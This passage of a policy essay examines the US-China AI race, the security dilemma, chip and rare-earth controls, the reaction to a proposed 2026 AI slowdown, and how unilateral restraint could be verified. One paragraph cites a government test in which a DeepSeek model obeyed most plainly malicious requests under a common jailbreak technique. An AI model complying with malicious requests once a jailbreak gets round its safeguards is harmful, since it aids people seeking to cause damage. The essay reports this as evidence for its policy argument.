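Company leaders have also told officials that they are in a race. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. After Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang said in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". That month Amodei (2025) co-wrote an article urging the new administration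 to secure the American lead with strong export controls. At a congressional hearing in June (U.S. Congress, 2025), a speaker put AI at the centre of "a new Cold War".

Officials had other sources for this view, including China's own plans and the intelligence agencies. Companies have more clearly influenced what counts as winning. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, measured American success by market share. By that measure, every Nvidia chip sold in China counts as a gain for the United States. At the same event, Amodei said that selling those chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". Each position suits a company's business, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

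Investment on the scale of $700 billion gives a government more reasons to want speed, because jobs, share prices and tax receipts come to depend on that spending. The American government also takes a cut of licensed chip sales to China. Opponents of the boom can then look disloyal. The *Washington Examiner* article suggests that China is stirring up local opposition to data centres, and the head of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, has made a similar claim.

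### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in a race that neither wants because measures that make one safer make the other less safe. In a 1978 paper, Jervis called this the security dilemma and argued that it is worst when states cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending.

AI meets the first condition and may meet the second. With Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. The same ability lets an attacker find flaws to exploit. The model's developer limited its release, which was meant to help defenders, but a Chinese security analyst quoted by Anthropic saw it as a weapon, writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

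Chip controls have the same effect. American officials presented the 2022 controls as a way to keep advanced computing from China's armed forces. But the chips that train military models also run factories and hospitals, so Beijing could reasonably see the controls as an attempt to hold back its whole economy. In September 2025, Washington extended its blacklist to listed firms' subsidiaries. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for chips, electric motors and weapons, and said it was protecting its national security. Trump called the move hostile and threatened new tariffs of 100 per cent. Each government described its own step as defensive and the other's as aggressive, and both suspended their measures in November.

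People who accept this account still disagree about what a large American lead would do. Anthropic argues that it would deter aggression and give Beijing a reason to co-operate on safety. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that China could see it as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI. The formal models give each side some support. In Gan's model, near equals struggle to sustain an agreement, but in Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard may race even when the leader would pause. A lead is therefore more useful for reaching an agreement if the leader also offers the follower something in return.

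### Is the interstate race real?

Amodei says a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because Chinese projects would take more risks with alignment and could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. Anthropic's paper adds that China's government could use AI to automate repression, which now depends on human enforcers, and that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to co-ordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also cites a government test in which one DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

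Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks what China would lead in. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots, factories or electricity, and a leaderboard lead might disappear with the next release. Anthropic partly accepts this point. It says "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and prefers to describe a continuing contest for advantage.

Transformer makes the stronger claim that Washington has misread what Beijing wants. China's main AI strategy, AI+, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which a state project to build AGI would require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Beijing has also kept hundreds of thousands of Nvidia H200s, the best chips it could buy,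 waiting in Hong Kong. It probably would not do that if it thought the next two years would be decisive.

Some of this evidence is becoming dated. Since Transformer published its article in May 2026, Zhipu has said it wants a model that trains itself, and the party's theory journal has written about an intelligence explosion. Strategy documents also change slowly, so they are a poor guide to what a government would do if it changed its mind. The evidence for competition between American and Chinese companies is overwhelming, and the evidence for military and economic rivalry between the governments is strong, but there is little evidence that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence. If it isn't, Beijing would give up less under a treaty limiting superintelligence than Washington tends to assume.

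Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with Transformer's writer on the underlying research, calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. That could happen if the two governments are in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back if the other does but will race if it expects the other to race.

### From a slowdown to the reaction against it

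The events of September 2026 show how quickly the interstate race can interfere with an attempt to slow the commercial one. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that, given the danger from China, American companies could slow down only by the amount of their lead. Two days later, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Trump's answer that whoever wins with AI wins. Trump also spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026) and said the only guardrail needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*, 2026).

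Trump thought the proposed AI slowdown would help China, and the commentator Leavy agreed in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Chinese state media called the same proposal an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments said that halting AI was not an option. The president was now using the China argument against companies that wanted to compete less, whereas in 2021 companies had used it against antitrust law, which is meant to protect competition.

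These were reactions to a proposal, since no slowdown had begun. Suppose Congress imposed Amodei's 60-day wait, which Gould and Bostock estimate would delay superintelligence by about four months. Chinese developers, three to seven months behind, would keep copying and publishing. At some point one of their models would top a well-known ranking, even if American companies had better ones in-house. Companies would ask for relief from the wait, and members of Congress who had voted for it would have to explain why China was ahead.

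Washington's response to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 suggests that a slowdown could collapse politically well before China overtook the United States. The model only matched recent American ones, but Trump called it a "wake-up call", as the Institute for Law & AI recounts. David Sacks said it proved Trump right to have revoked Biden's executive order on AI, although Trump had revoked the order the day R1 came out and could hardly have been responding to it. The government could calm such a reaction by publishing an estimate of the gap between the two countries that included unreleased models, but Beijing would then also learn how far behind it was.

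Politics can also shift toward co-operation on safety. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged significant safety legislation or global co-operation unlikely before a major incident. There is still no federal law, but Trump endorsed the White House accord within two weeks of the article, and in November he was talking about joint guardrails with Xi.

### Can restraint at home make an agreement more credible?

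If the American government had already limited its own companies, it could deliver the limits it offered Beijing. Limiting them might also help people in China who want limits there. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for them to argue for safety guardrails. The Center for American Progress urged American officials to use the September talks to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the pace of AI.

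Unilateral restraint has a mixed historical record. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and the partial test ban followed within two months. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, which helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention. But Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had stopped. The Soviet Union could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere but could not check that American laboratories had closed their weapons programme.

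A slowdown inside AI companies is closer to the second case, so it would reassure Beijing only if outsiders could confirm it. Embedded evaluators are a first step, but those now at Anthropic and OpenAI work for private organisations that the companies chose, so Chinese officials have little reason to rely on their findings.

Under Amodei's condition, American companies would slow down only as far as their lead allows. The United States would never risk falling behind, so Beijing would learn little about whether Washington would accept a more equal position. Combining the slowdown with tighter chip controls makes it look even more like a way to stay ahead. A longer slowdown would be more convincing abroad but much harder to defend at home. The government could ease this conflict by making part of the slowdown conditional, for instance by extending a speed limit only if China adopted one that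 inspectors could check.

The Pentagon dispute could weaken American promises about military AI. In Shenzhen, Bessent said both countries wanted humans involved in military decisions. Nine months earlier, his government had tried to punish a company for insisting on a contract term prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare. The two positions are compatible if the Pentagon objected only to a supplier setting the rules, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for a written commitment.
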